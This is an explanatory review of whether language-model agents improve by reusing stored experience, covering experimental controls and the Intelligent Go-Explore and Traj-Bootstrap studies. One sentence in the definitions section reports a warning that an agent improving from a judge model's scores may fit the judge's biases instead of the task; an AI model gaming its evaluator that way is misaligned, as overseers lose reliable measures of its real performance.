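# Can language-model agents improve across tasks by reusing what they have already solved?

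## The question, and what would count as an answer

A language model reads text and produces more text. Developers turn one into an agent by running it in a loop. The model reads a task, chooses an action such as opening a file or querying a database, sees the result, and chooses again until it finishes the task or gives up. Unless the agent has a way to keep what it finds, it begins every task from the same point. If it works out on Monday how a company's database stores prices, it has to work that out again on Tuesday.

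Since 2023, researchers have built many ways for language-model agents to reuse their earlier solutions, largely in the hope that each solved problem will make the next one a little easier. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024), for example, describes an agent that archives the states it discovers. The paper suggests that the agent's solutions "could potentially be used for downstream reinforcement learning" or could improve the model on later tasks through in-context learning. But the archive could also go unused, or help only with the problems that filled it. Telling these outcomes apart requires clear terms and careful experiments.

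### The basic terms

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) includes a test environment that illustrates most of the terms. An agent has to answer 40 questions about a database of product reviews whose labels the researchers deliberately obscured. A column named "vrf" holds verified status. Prices appear in whole cents for electronics and in dollars for other product groups. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and it scores higher the fewer it uses.

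A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt: the question, the agent's reasoning, every query and result, and the final answer. An *archive* is any store of past finds that an agent or its training process can draw on later. Here it might be a text file containing the line "electronics prices are in cents". Other archives hold whole trajectories, saved game positions or working code. A *skill* is a procedure that the agent stores to reuse on a class of tasks, such as a short routine that converts every price to dollars.

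The *weights* are the numbers inside the model that training sets. Answering a question about the database does not change them, and a model whose weights stay the same is *frozen*. A frozen model can still behave differently when its prompt changes, which is called *in-context learning*. For example, the model can divide by 100 if the prompt includes the line about cents, but otherwise it has to rediscover the convention.

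*Reinforcement learning* (RL) changes the model's weights. The model tries actions, a reward scores the outcome, and training makes the actions that earned reward more likely. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that receives a reward of 1 for a stable grasp and 0 otherwise. After enough grasps, training has changed the controller itself, so the prompt doesn't have to include a reminder.

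That 1 or 0 can come from a *verifier*, a program or rule that scores an attempt without relying on the agent's own judgement, such as a set of tests that a piece of code either passes or fails. Many tasks have no such check, so researchers often use another language model as a judge. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, warn that an agent that improves using a judge's scores may end up fitting the judge's biases instead of the task.

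Stored experience from earlier tasks can also make an agent perform worse on a new one. This is called *negative transfer*. For example, Asawa and colleagues rename tables and reformat columns halfway through the database questions. An agent that still trusts its old notes may then do worse than one with no notes.

### The loop

Systems that reuse experience run some version of this cycle. Here, θₜ denotes the model's weights and Mₜ its archive when it receives task xₜ.

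1. The agent attempts xₜ, using θₜ and whatever part of Mₜ reaches its prompt. This produces a trajectory τₜ.
2. A verifier or a judge gives the trajectory a score rₜ.
3. An update rule T changes the archive in the light of the new experience eₜ, which consists of the task, the trajectory and the score: Mₜ₊₁ = T(Mₜ, eₜ).
4. The system makes the archive available for reuse, either through the prompt or through training.
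5. The agent attempts a new task xₜ₊₁.

The two routes differ at the fourth step. On the *prompt route*, the weights stay fixed, θₜ₊₁ = θₜ, and anything the agent has gained is stored in Mₜ₊₁, which later prompts draw on. On the *weight route*, a training procedure U uses the archive as data to update the weights, θₜ₊₁ = U(θₜ, Mₜ₊₁), and the retrained model may never use the archive again. A system can use both routes. Ren and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. They describe an agent as its weights plus a *scaffold* of prompts, memory, tools and control logic, and classify methods by which of the two changes while the other stays fixed.

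*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes the practical consequences of choosing between storing lessons in an external archive and training them into the model's weights. People can read, correct or delete an entry in an archive. But the agent has to find the entry at the right moment, and as the archive grows, a useful note can rank so low in the search results that the agent no longer finds it. Weights need no search, and what the model learns in training may generalise beyond the episode it came from. But training costs more, can damage other abilities, and leaves no easy way to remove a single bad lesson.

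On either route, a change in the store is not evidence that the agent has learned. The same survey distinguishes four conditions: the archive must preserve the record, and the agent must get access to it, use it, and do better as a result. The note about cents can fail at any of them. A clean-up may delete it, the search may miss it, or the model may have it in the prompt and not use it. The model may also wrongly apply it to books, whose prices were already in dollars.

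### Three claims

People who say that an agent improves from experience may mean that it gets better results on the problem it is working on, that it gets better results on new tasks, or that its earlier gains make later gains larger. They often treat these as one claim, but each needs its own evidence.

An agent stuck on a single proof can record its dead ends, avoid them, and eventually find the proof. If the proof was worth having, that is a real result even if nothing carries over to other problems. But to show that the record of dead ends helped, we have to compare the agent with a copy that makes the same number of fresh attempts without it. *Hippo* (2026), which proposes its own memory method, states that more attempts alone can raise success, so a method that claims to learn from experience has to beat direct retries.

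An agent can solve more and more of a fixed set of puzzles without learning anything, simply by retrying the ones it missed. Suppose an agent that never learns has a 30% chance of solving any puzzle in a set of 100 on each attempt. It works through the set, saves each solution in an archive, and then retries the unsolved puzzles. On average, it has solved 30 puzzles after one round, 51 after two, 66 after three, 76 after four and 83 after five. (The expected share after k rounds is 1 − 0.7ᵏ.) A chart of the share solved against the size of the archive would look like a learning curve, but the results would be the same if someone emptied the archive before every round and kept count of the solved puzzles. Given one attempt at each of 100 new puzzles, the agent would still solve about 30.

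*EvoLink-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from streams of linked tasks, distinguishes local correction from long-term learning. Retries can produce local correction, but only later tasks can test whether an agent has learned over the long term.

### What it takes to show a gain on new tasks

The first requirement is *held-out tasks*, which the agent never attempted while its archive was being built. How new they are also matters. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* separates a replay of the same or a nearly identical episode, an unseen variant from the same family, and a distinct task that shares some structure with the old ones. For the database agent, these might be an old question in new words, a new question about the same tables, and a question about another database that follows the same odd conventions. Passing the replay is weak evidence of transfer, because the agent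 can look up its old answer.

Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Plasticity*, make a similar separation with board games. They score a frozen model on its practice games, on held-out games at the intended practice difficulty, and on held-out games against stronger opponents. Each game starts with a fresh prompt history, so the agent can carry over only the files it chose to save.

The tasks also need to have something in common that the agent can reuse. Asawa and colleagues require the tasks in a sequence to share a structure that the agent can discover from experience and could not already know from its training. Without a shared structure, if an archive brings no benefit, the reason may be only that the tasks were unrelated.

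Even a gain on held-out tasks has rival explanations. The memory survey sets out a list of comparisons that remove them:

| Control | What the experimenter does | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reset baseline | Runs the same agent on the same tasks with its stored experience removed | The model could already do this |
| Full history in the prompt | Supplies the raw record of earlier attempts, without selecting or condensing it | Any additional history would have helped |
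| Fixed library | Supplies a reference collection that never grows | Good documents help, whoever collected them |
| Equal compute | Gives the comparison agent the same budget for attempts and reasoning | The gain came from extra work |
| Held-out tasks | Tests on tasks that played no part in building the archive | The agent is recalling stored answers |

Measuring this improvement depends mainly on comparing the agent with a reset baseline. The survey defines the benefit of accumulated experience as ΔPₜ = P_stateful(t) − P_reset(t), the score with the stored state minus the score without it on a matched task. Asawa and colleagues compute the same kind of difference question by question, because later questions may happen to be easier, which would raise any agent's scores, with or without a memory. Subtracting the memoryless score on the same question removes that effect.

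They then divide the average difference by the room the agent had left to improve. With a maximum of 100, a rise from 20 to 60 and a rise from 80 to 90 both score 0.5. This makes scores comparable across tasks, but readers still need the raw numbers to see how much better the agent became.

A positive ΔPₜ does not by itself identify its cause. The agent with memory may also have kept its conversation history or some files in its tools, and any of these could be responsible. If the memory is an external archive, experimenters can narrow down the cause by switching off writing, switching off reading, or clearing the archive. These tests do not work when the agent learns through changes to its weights, since deleting the archive after training leaves the new weights in place. Experimenters then have to compare the trained model with a version that has different weights, such as an earlier saved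 copy.

If an agent with a carefully managed archive beats the reset baseline but only ties with the history control, a copy with its old transcripts pasted into the prompt, then the experience helped but managing it did not improve the score. If the agent ties with the library control, which has a well-chosen manual, then gathering the material through its own attempts gave it no further advantage, at least on those tasks.

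Equal compute is hard to arrange because agents spend compute on the archive as well as on the tasks. Singh and colleagues include the practice games, the model calls that revise the stored files, and the revisions that their checks reject in their compute totals. The act of writing may also affect results, and *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) lists it among the things an experiment should separate from experience, alongside added computation, repeated attempts and variation between runs. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) argues for several complete runs with the tasks in shuffled order, because a single lucky run or task order can be mistaken for learning.

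### What it takes to show that gains compound

An agent's score can rise every round without its gains compounding. If its held-out success rates over four rounds were 40%, 50%, 55% and 57%, its gains would accumulate, but each would be smaller than the one before. More generally, Luo and colleagues point out that a fixed procedure can keep producing better versions of a self-improving system without any recursion.

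*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a *swap test* for whether a procedure for improving a system has itself improved. The experimenter gives an early and a later version of the procedure the same starting system and budget, then scores the systems they produce. The scoring uses tasks that were not used to choose the improvements, and a grader that does not share the errors of whatever judge guided them. If the later version produces the better system, it is the better improver. To show compounding, Chen and colleagues ask for repeated swap tests in which that advantage grows over a stated horizon, with the total cost reported.

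An archive complicates this, because the same notes can raise today's score and also help the agent learn tomorrow. A version of the test for archives might go as follows. Two copies of one agent practise on software that neither has met, with equal budgets. One carries the archive from its first month of work, the other the archive from its sixth. If the copy with the six-month archive merely starts higher, that is transfer. If it also climbs further during practice, the older experience has helped it to learn. (The copy that starts higher has less room to climb, so here the headroom correction really matters.)

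*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) uses a different pair of controls for an agent that rewrites its own code. In one variant, the original agent makes every edit, and the edits accumulate. In the other, each revised agent makes the next revision but cannot see the records of earlier ones. These comparisons can show whether an evolving editor, or access to the records, helps over a whole run. Chen and colleagues rate the comparison with a fixed editor below a swap test as evidence of a better improver. That ranking makes sense because, after the first few edits, the two editors are no longer working on the same code.

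Another measure is *plasticity*, which Singh and colleagues define as held-out gain per unit of learning cost, (S_T − S₀)/C_T, where S₀ and S_T are the scores at the start and at checkpoint T, and C_T is everything spent on learning up to then. If gains compound, each further point should add less to C_T than the last, at least until scores approach their ceiling. But the learning cost per point could also fall because the remaining lessons are easier, and a swap test would still have to rule that out. Such tests are rare. Of the 26 studies in Chen and colleagues' census that claimed a better improvement procedure, only 4 compared an earlier and a later procedure from identical starting points at a matched budget.

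## Intelligent Go-Explore: an archive of discovered states

Lu and colleagues took both the archive and the hope that an agent's stored discoveries could be used in later training from Go-Explore, a family of algorithms for hard video games and robot tasks that predates language-model agents. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) had already carried out half of this plan in *First return, then explore*. They built an archive of game states, then used reinforcement learning to train a player from its best entries.

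### Classic Go-Explore

*Montezuma's Revenge* is an Atari game in which the player moves through rooms full of traps, collecting keys and treasure. An untrained agent that presses random buttons almost never earns points, so reinforcement learning has almost no reward to learn from. Ecoffet and colleagues trace the failures of earlier algorithms on such games to two problems. In *detachment*, the algorithm loses track of a promising place before exploring it properly. In *derailment*, the algorithm tries to return to such a place, but its random exploratory moves keep it from getting there.

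Go-Explore deals with both by keeping a record of where it has been. Its archive at first contains only the opening state of the game, and it repeats four steps:

1. It picks a state from the archive at random, favouring states it has rarely visited. (In the basic version, the weight of a state is 1/√(C + 1), where C counts the exploration rounds that passed through it.)
2. It goes straight back to that state, without exploring on the way.
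3. It explores from there with up to 100 random actions.
4. It adds any new states to the archive, together with the moves that led to them.

Almost all frames of a game differ slightly from one another, so the algorithm shrinks each frame to a coarse greyscale picture and groups states with matching pictures into one *cell*. If it later finds a shorter or higher-scoring route to a known cell, that route replaces the old one.

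The second step depends on jumping back to an arbitrary moment, which Atari games don't normally allow. The researchers used software that imitates the Atari system and can save and reload the game at any point (UBC Computer Science, 2021).

### Training a player from the archive

Exploration produces a list of button presses for each cell. The list works only if the game responds in exactly the same way every time. The standard Atari test prevents this with *sticky actions*, which sometimes make the game repeat the player's previous action instead of the new one, so a fixed list of moves soon fails.

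Go-Explore therefore has a second phase, which Ecoffet and colleagues call *robustification*. It uses the best trajectories from ten separate explorations as demonstrations, in place of the recordings of human experts that other researchers use. Training starts near the end of a demonstration, where a few correct moves are enough to earn the next reward. Once the network does about as well as the demonstration from there, the starting point moves back a little, and this repeats until the network can play from the beginning. Sticky actions stay on throughout, so the network has to learn to respond to what is on the screen, including when a move goes wrong.

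On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the exploration phase averaged 24,758 points, and the trained network averaged 43,791 with sticky actions on. The best earlier algorithm scored 11,618, and the average human player scored 4,753. When the researchers defined the cells by room, position, level and keys held, instead of by coarse pictures, the trained networks averaged 1,731,645, above the human world record of 1.2 million.

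Only part of the rise from 24,758 to 43,791 comes from learning. The lower figure averages good and bad explorations, while each network had ten demonstrations and could follow the best one. In three of the eleven games that the researchers took through both phases, the trained network scored below the exploration average. The score on *Gravitar* fell from 13,385 to 7,588, though the network was playing under harder conditions.

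A robotics experiment provides stronger evidence for the archive's value as a source of training data. A simulated arm had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, and it earned a reward only if it succeeded. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained for a billion frames without earning a reward. Go-Explore found successful trajectories within 20 million frames, and training on these stored trajectories produced a reliable controller in 198 of 200 runs.

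But every network was trained and tested on the same game, or the same shelf. Sticky actions make each attempt slightly different, which tests robustness, but in the terms of the previous section the test is still close to a replay. The researchers did not test whether a network trained on *Montezuma's Revenge* would learn *Pitfall* faster. So the precedent supports updating a network's weights as a way to improve within one problem, which took about 2 billion frames of exploration and 10 billion of training for a typical game.

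A variant of the algorithm comes closer to compounding gains. It trains a network during exploration and uses it to return to saved states instead of reloading them. After each return, it chooses with equal probability between exploring with random actions and exploring with the network. The two methods found new cells equally often at the start of training, but over the whole run the network found about four times as many new cells as random actions did, since a network that has learned to pass an obstacle can pass it again. The random choice between methods rules out easier starting points as the explanation, so earlier learning did make later discovery easier, though all within one game.

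### A language model in charge of the archive

Classic Go-Explore relies on rules that people write for each kind of problem, for what counts as a new state, which states to favour and how to explore. Lu and colleagues hand these decisions to a *foundation model*, their term for a large model trained on broad data, in this case GPT-4. In each round, the model selects the most promising saved state, chooses actions from there, and judges whether each resulting state is "interestingly new" enough to keep. In larger environments, the system first saves everything, and the model then chooses which entries to delete. The system also gives the model a list of the actions already tried from each saved state, so that the model doesn't repeat them.

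Game of 24 shows how the parts fit together. The player gets four numbers and has to combine them into 24, using each exactly once. A state is the set of numbers still available, and an action replaces two of them with their sum, difference, product or quotient. For the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, a run might go as follows:

| Round | State the model selects | Operations it tries | Archive afterwards |
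|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 9, 10, 13) | 10 + 13 = 23, then 4 × 9 = 36, then 36 − 23 = 13 | (4, 9, 10, 13) |
| 2 | (4, 9, 10, 13) | 10 − 4 = 6, then 6 + 9 = 15, then 13 + 15 = 28 | (4, 9, 10, 13) and (6, 9, 13) |
| 3 | (6, 9, 13) | 13 − 9 = 4, then 6 × 4 = 24 | Solved |

After the first round, the model keeps none of the new states because 4, 9 and 23 look unpromising, and they are in fact a dead end. The list of tried actions now includes 10 + 13, so in the second round the model tries a different first step. That attempt also fails, but the model keeps the intermediate state (6, 9, 13). In the third round it starts from that state, sees that it has already tried 6 + 9, subtracts 9 from 13 instead, and solves the puzzle. An agent without an archive would have had to find 10 − 4 again before it could correct the later mistake.

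Intelligent Go-Explore clears its archive at the start of every task. When the task ends, it returns only the best trajectory it found.

### What the experiments found in 2024

Lu and colleagues gave the agent up to 150 operations, in 50 rounds of three, for each Game of 24 puzzle. It solved all 100 test puzzles within that limit, on average 70.8% faster than depth-first search, a mechanical method that follows each line of play to its end before backing up. The same GPT-4 solved 70% when asked for one action after another. *ReAct*, which has the model write out its reasoning before each action, solved 82%.

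BabyAI is a small grid world where the agent sees only what lies in front of it and follows instructions such as "pick up X and then go to Y". On the hardest type of task, putting one object next to another, Intelligent Go-Explore succeeded in 84% of 25 runs and ReAct in 48%. Both did far better than GLAM, a language model that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning for 1.5 million steps in this environment. The strength of GPT-4 probably explains much of the lead over GLAM, since ReAct did far better than GLAM without keeping an archive.

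The third test used TextWorld, a collection of text adventures. In The Cooking Game, the agent has to find a recipe, gather and prepare the ingredients, and eat the meal. Intelligent Go-Explore finished 92% of the games, while ReAct finished 56%. In Coin Collector, a maze of 40 rooms, Intelligent Go-Explore was the only method that found the coin.

Some of that advantage comes from Intelligent Go-Explore's ability to reload any room in its archive. The shortest route to the coin took 20 steps and an episode lasted 25, so an agent that had to walk out of every dead end had time for very few. All the agents had the same number of steps in the environment, but Intelligent Go-Explore made additional model calls to select states and prune the archive, so the comparison did not control for compute.

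To find out which parts mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time. They replaced the model's choices with random ones, or saved every state without filtering:

| Version | Game of 24 | BabyAI, "put next to" | The Cooking Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100% | 84% | 92% |
| Random actions | 68% | 24% | 0% |
| Random choice of saved state | 96% | 48% | 76% |
| No archive filtering | 93% | 64% | 64% |
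| No list of tried actions | 33% | 72% | 72% |
| Classic Go-Explore | 38% | 4% | 0% |

Without filtering, the agent succeeded in 16 of 25 games (64%) in The Cooking Game, down from 23 (92%). The average archive grew from about 4 states to 22 in that game, and from about 26 to 204 in BabyAI. So the agent did better with a smaller archive, although 25 games per version is a small sample and the uncertainty ranges overlap.

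Choosing actions at random did more harm than any other change in both of the longer environments. An archived state, such as a kitchen with a cookbook, is little use to an agent that can't think of sensible actions to take there, and GPT-4's knowledge of what to do came from its original training. In Game of 24, the list of actions already tried mattered most. A puzzle takes only three operations, so most of the difficulty is in trying different first operations.

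### Why Reflexion did not help

Lu and colleagues also tested *Reflexion*, which adds a simple form of memory to ReAct by putting the agent's previous attempt at the task into the prompt and asking the model to learn from its mistakes. This did not help in the TextWorld games. In The Cooking Game, Reflexion reached 52%, compared with 56% for ReAct.

They hypothesize that the record of a long first attempt fills so much of the prompt that the model can't use it well, whereas filtering keeps the archive short. Performance fell without filtering, which fits this explanation, but they did not test it directly, for example by giving Reflexion a shortened record. They left Reflexion out of the BabyAI experiments because including episodes of up to 128 steps in the prompt would have cost too much.

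In their Game of 24 experiments, an attempt takes three operations, so the previous episode is short. If length were the only problem, Reflexion should have done no worse than ReAct with any model. It was level with ReAct with GPT-4 (83% against 82%) and well ahead with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (80% against 58%), but behind with the open model Llama-3 400B (54% against 68%). The differences are noisy, but the benefit also seems to depend on how well a model can draw a lesson from a failed attempt.

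Reflexion used a previous attempt at the same task, so even a large benefit would have been what the previous section called local correction.

### What the proposal says

At the end of their method description, Lu and colleagues propose that the agent's solutions could be used for reinforcement learning and could "even improve the foundation model in subsequent tasks through in-context learning". They call both possibilities "exciting avenues for future research" but tested neither. Their experiments never carry an archive from one task to the next or change GPT-4's weights.

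An appendix suggests fine-tuning the model on the trajectories that the agent discovers, or using them to train a separate agent by imitation or reinforcement learning. It also suggests putting successful trajectories in the prompt to help the model cope with environments that involve chance, which would test robustness on the same task. Elsewhere the paper raises the possibility of training a model to copy the agent's way of exploring and then letting it improve from there. This would store a search method instead of solutions, and a good method may carry over to problems where the old solutions are useless. In later work by other researchers, Traj-Bootstrap puts past successes into prompts, and ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover run reinforcement learning on stored solutions.

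The phrase "improve the foundation model" conflates the model with the agent, meaning the model together with whatever the archive adds to its prompt. In-context learning could improve the agent, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged, even after a thousand solved tasks. Lu and colleagues may have meant only that the agent improves, since people often speak of improving a model when they mean its results. The distinction matters for the idea that successes build on one another, because someone who uses the same model without the archive gets no benefit. Only fine-tuning the model, or applying reinforcement learning to it, would improve the foundation model in the literal sense.

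The paper contains one piece of evidence on whether solved problems in a prompt help with new ones, from an experiment designed to test how much the results depended on careful prompting. The standard Game of 24 prompt included a few worked solutions to puzzles with other starting numbers. Without these examples, plain GPT-4 fell from 70% to 35%, ReAct from 82% to 71%, and Intelligent Go-Explore only from 100% to 96%.

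So worked solutions can help a frozen model with later puzzles, at least when it has no better method. But people supplied these examples and they never changed, so they are a fixed library in the sense of the previous section. The agent that solves everything is the most likely to fill an archive, but it also had the least to gain from the examples.

### What the proposal assumes

Lu and colleagues state that their method assumes the agent can return to any earlier state by reloading it. Games and simulators allow this, but an agent can't unsend an email or undo a robot's crash. They suggest that the agent could instead train a policy to find its way back, or follow a past trajectory placed in its prompt. A version of Go-Explore that returns to saved states with a trained policy averaged 97,728 points on *Montezuma's Revenge* using game-specific cells, which shows that the first option can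 work, though it is less efficient than reloading.

Reloading can also fill an archive with solutions that aren't worth learning from. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine a robot that has to cross a busy highway, either through the traffic or over a bridge. If the robot can save and reload its progress between cars, it will eventually find a lucky path through the traffic. Because this path is shorter, it replaces the safe route over the bridge in the archive, even though no amount of training can make it reliable. Lu and colleagues ran their experiments in deterministic environments, where this problem doesn't arise.

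The proposal also needs a way to tell which stored attempts succeeded. That was easy in these experiments, because arithmetic can check whether the result is 24 and the game reports when the agent has won. The model's judgement of what is interesting only guided the search. Even there, Lu and colleagues note that a model that thought nothing purple could be interesting would never explore purple states. If the same judgement decided which trajectories to train on or copy into later prompts, such an error would spread to later tasks, and no score from the environment would reveal it.

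Finally, later tasks have to resemble earlier ones in a way that the stored material captures. TextWorld generates its mazes at random, so knowing the route to one coin doesn't help an agent find the next. The recipes and kitchens in the Cooking Game have more in common. The prompt for that game included advice to match the exact colours and names of ingredients and not to inspect empty furniture. When the researchers removed this advice, Intelligent Go-Explore's success rate fell from 92% to 72%, although plain GPT-4 did no worse without it. An agent might have worked out such tips from its own past games, but Intelligent Go-Explore's archive stores only states, so it could not have kept them.

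The same is true of Game of 24. The solution to 4, 9, 10 and 13 was (10 − 4) × (13 − 9), and those operations don't help with 2, 8, 8 and 14. But the second puzzle can be solved with (14 − 8) × (8 ÷ 2), and both solutions end with 6 × 4. A useful note from the first puzzle would therefore be "try to make a 6 and a 4", which the agent would have to generalise from the trajectory. Even that note might add nothing, because Lu and colleagues think GPT-4 probably recognises pairs like 6 and 4 already.

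## Traj-Bootstrap: past successes as examples in the prompt

People wrote the worked solutions that helped plain GPT-4 with new Game of 24 puzzles. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025), the agent produces its own examples. The basic method, Traj-Bootstrap, saves the full trajectory of every task the agent solves. For each new task, it copies the most relevant parts of those trajectories into the prompt as examples. The model's weights don't change, so this is a fairly direct test of Lu and colleagues' suggestion that solved tasks could help with later ones through in-context learning.

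### From one solved task to the next

Traj-Bootstrap runs on a ReAct agent, which writes out a thought before each action. Sarukkai and colleagues add a short plan at the start of each task. Because the thoughts are saved, the system can later search the archive for moments when the agent was thinking about something similar.

One test environment is ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent explores by typing commands and reading short descriptions of what it finds. Suppose the task is to put a clean plate on the dining table. The agent plans to find a plate, wash it and carry it to the table. It searches two cabinets, finds a plate in the second, reasons that it should wash the plate before putting it down, and types a command to clean it in the sink. Once the plate is on the table, the simulator reports success, and the system adds the whole trajectory to the archive.

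Some time later, the agent has to put a clean knife in a drawer. The plate task can now help in several places:

1. Before the agent acts, the system looks for past tasks with similar goals. It finds the plate task and shows the agent the old plan, and the agent writes a similar one for the knife.
2. At each step, the agent writes a thought, such as "I have the knife and now need to clean it". The system searches the archive for steps with a similar goal, plan and thought.
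3. The search returns the moment when the agent was holding the dirty plate. The agent sees a cleaning command that worked and adapts it to the knife.
4. If the agent finishes the task, the knife trajectory joins the archive too.

If the agent fails, the system stores nothing. Sarukkai and colleagues explain on their project page that this keeps the method simple and avoids having to work out which step caused the failure.

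The search relies on *embeddings*. A neural network converts each piece of text into a vector (a list of numbers), and texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two texts with vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

This equals 1 when the vectors point the same way. The system compares the goal, the plan and the thought separately and averages the results. A stored step that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 averages 0.7. Another that scores 0.6, 0.7 and 0.95 averages 0.75, so it ranks higher even though it comes from a less similar task.

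### Results on new tasks

Sarukkai and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and averaged the results of five runs. Besides ALFWorld, they used InterCode-SQL, where the agent answers questions by querying a database, and Wordcraft, where it combines elements such as earth and water to make a target item. The last row of the table adds two ways of *curating* the archive, or choosing what to keep in it, which are discussed below.

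| Version | ALFWorld | InterCode-SQL | Wordcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting examples only | 73% | 75% | 55% |
| Traj-Bootstrap | 89% | 79% | 64% |
| Traj-Bootstrap with both curation methods | 93% | 82% | 68% |

The agent in the first row has a few human-written examples, and its archive never grows. Otherwise it is the same agent. Sarukkai and colleagues hold the number of examples in each prompt fixed and change only which examples appear. The comparison therefore serves as a reset baseline and also rules out a longer prompt as the cause of the gain.

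The test tasks weren't used to build the archive, but they closely resemble the practice tasks. In *Building Self-Improving LLM Agents*, a blog post about this system and a related one, Sarukkai and Zhang claim better performance on "unseen tasks of the same type", which is the middle level of novelty from the first section. An archive of household chores might not help at all with database questions.

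The paper also compares the archive with direct retries. On ALFWorld, Traj-Bootstrap does about as well in one attempt as the baseline does in two or three. With both curation methods, it gains 20 points over a single baseline attempt, while four baseline attempts gain 21. Those four attempts solve about 94% of the tasks. They would solve 99.5% (1 − 0.27⁴) if each had an independent 73% chance of success, so the baseline evidently fails some tasks repeatedly.

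Retries need a verifier during the real work to determine when the agent should try again, whereas Traj-Bootstrap needs one only while it fills the archive. But filling the full ALFWorld archive took 3,500 practice attempts, so the better choice depends on the number of tasks. For 200 tasks, allowing three attempts at each would add at most 400 attempts. For 100,000 tasks, building the archive would take far fewer extra attempts than retrying.

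The larger GPT-4o reached 88% on ALFWorld with only the starting examples, so adding the archive helped about as much as upgrading the model. Sarukkai and colleagues estimate that keeping GPT-4o-mini and using their method would save more than $500,000 over a million tasks.

### The first hundred tasks

Most of the improvement on ALFWorld comes early. The first 100 practice tasks raise the agent's score from 73% to about 84%. The next 3,400 add only 5 more points, roughly 1/75 as much per task.

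Some slowdown is inevitable because an agent that succeeds 84% of the time has less room to improve, but this explains little of the slowdown here. The first 100 tasks eliminated 41% of the baseline's failures (11 points out of 27). The next 3,400 eliminated 31% of the remaining failures (5 points out of 16), using 34 times as many tasks. After the first 100 tasks, each doubling of the number of tasks added about one point.

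Sarukkai and colleagues argue that the quality of the stored trajectories matters as well as their number, but Traj-Bootstrap keeps every success regardless of quality. Repetition probably contributes too. ALFWorld has only six types of chore, so after 100 tasks the archive is likely to contain several good examples of each, and another trajectory about washing something and putting it away adds little.

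Sarukkai and Zhang write that "experience compounds" in systems like this one, meaning that each success becomes a resource for solving later problems. Traj-Bootstrap does reuse its successes this way, but its gains shrink quickly, so they don't compound in the stricter sense used in the first section.

### Why runs diverge, and how curation helps

Two runs of Traj-Bootstrap with the same model and starting examples can end up with archives of different quality. Suppose one run solves an early washing task and another fails it. Only the first then has that example to follow the next time something needs washing. Early successes also influence how the agent approaches later tasks. If it searches every cabinet before looking at the countertops in the first stored trajectory, it may copy that habit in later attempts, succeed anyway, and add more examples of it to the archive.

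The first curation method works on whole archives. It borrows from *population-based training*, in which researchers train several models at once and periodically replace the weakest with copies of the strongest. Several agents work through the same practice tasks in parallel, each with its own archive. After 10, 20, 40, 80 tasks and so on, the system compares the agents' recent success rates and replaces the worst agent's archive with a copy of the best agent's. This happens nine times over 3,500 tasks, including four times in the first 100, when a bad start can do the most damage.

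The early comparisons are noisy. An agent with a true success rate of 80% will often solve seven or nine of its first ten tasks, so the system may copy an archive that did well only by luck. Still, the method raised the success rate on ALFWorld from 89% to 91%.

The second method evaluates individual trajectories, because Sarukkai and colleagues found that some successful trajectories lead to failure when the agent uses them as examples. An agent may reach its goal despite a bad decision. In the plate task, it might have reasoned that plates are usually in the fridge, looked there first, and later found one in a cabinet. The verifier accepts the final result, so the trajectory enters the archive with its poor reasoning included.

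To find the better examples, the system gives each trajectory τ a value:

Q(τ) = Σ oᵢ fᵢ(τ) / Σ fᵢ(τ)

Both sums run over the later tasks for which the system retrieved τ. The outcome oᵢ is 1 if the agent solved task i and 0 if it failed, and fᵢ(τ) counts how often the system retrieved τ during that task. (The count can exceed one because the system searches repeatedly as the task goes on.)

Suppose two parallel agents both solved the plate task. The system later retrieved the first agent's trajectory six times during one successful task, three times during another, and three times during a failed task, so the trajectory's value is (6 + 3) / 12 = 0.75. It retrieved the second agent's trajectory twice during a successful task and six times during a failed one, for a value of 2 / 8 = 0.25. For each practice task, the system keeps only the trajectory with the highest value, here the first agent's,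 and combines the kept trajectories into a single archive.

Q measures association, so it can't show that an example caused a success. Every prompt contains several examples, and all of them share the credit for a success. A mediocre trajectory in a strong archive will therefore look better than it is. Comparing trajectories for the same practice task reduces this problem, since the system tends to retrieve them for similar later tasks.

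Choosing individual examples, the second method, helped most on Wordcraft, where it raised success from 64% to 72%. Adding the first method lowered that to 68%, although the combination gave the best results on the other two benchmarks. Both methods use several agents, so they make several times as many practice attempts as a single run of Traj-Bootstrap. The second method can also take examples from any task that at least one agent solved. Some of the improvement may come from this extra practice and wider coverage rather than from the selection.

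### Does the archive improve its own collection?

The project page describes Traj-Bootstrap as a positive feedback loop, in which more successes provide better examples, which lead to more successes. This requires the archive to improve the practice attempts as well as the test results. The agent should do better on its thousandth practice task because of what it stored from the first 999, and the resulting trajectories should improve the final archive.

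In all of Sarukkai and colleagues' collection runs, the agent draws on the growing archive, so their results don't show whether reusing successes during practice improves the test score. They did not test a simpler method, in which the agent attempts all 3,500 practice tasks using only the starting examples, saves its successes, and uses them for the first time on the test. If that agent also scored 89%, reusing successes during practice would have contributed nothing to the score.

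A rough calculation suggests that the number of extra successes can't matter much on ALFWorld. If success rates during practice are similar to those on the test, an agent with only the starting examples would save about 2,550 trajectories from 3,500 tasks. An agent that succeeded 89% of the time from the beginning would save about 3,100, or 22% more. At one point per doubling of saved trajectories, the extra 22% would add about 0.3 points. Feedback could still help by producing cleaner trajectories or by enabling the agent to solve types of task that the baseline hardly ever solves.

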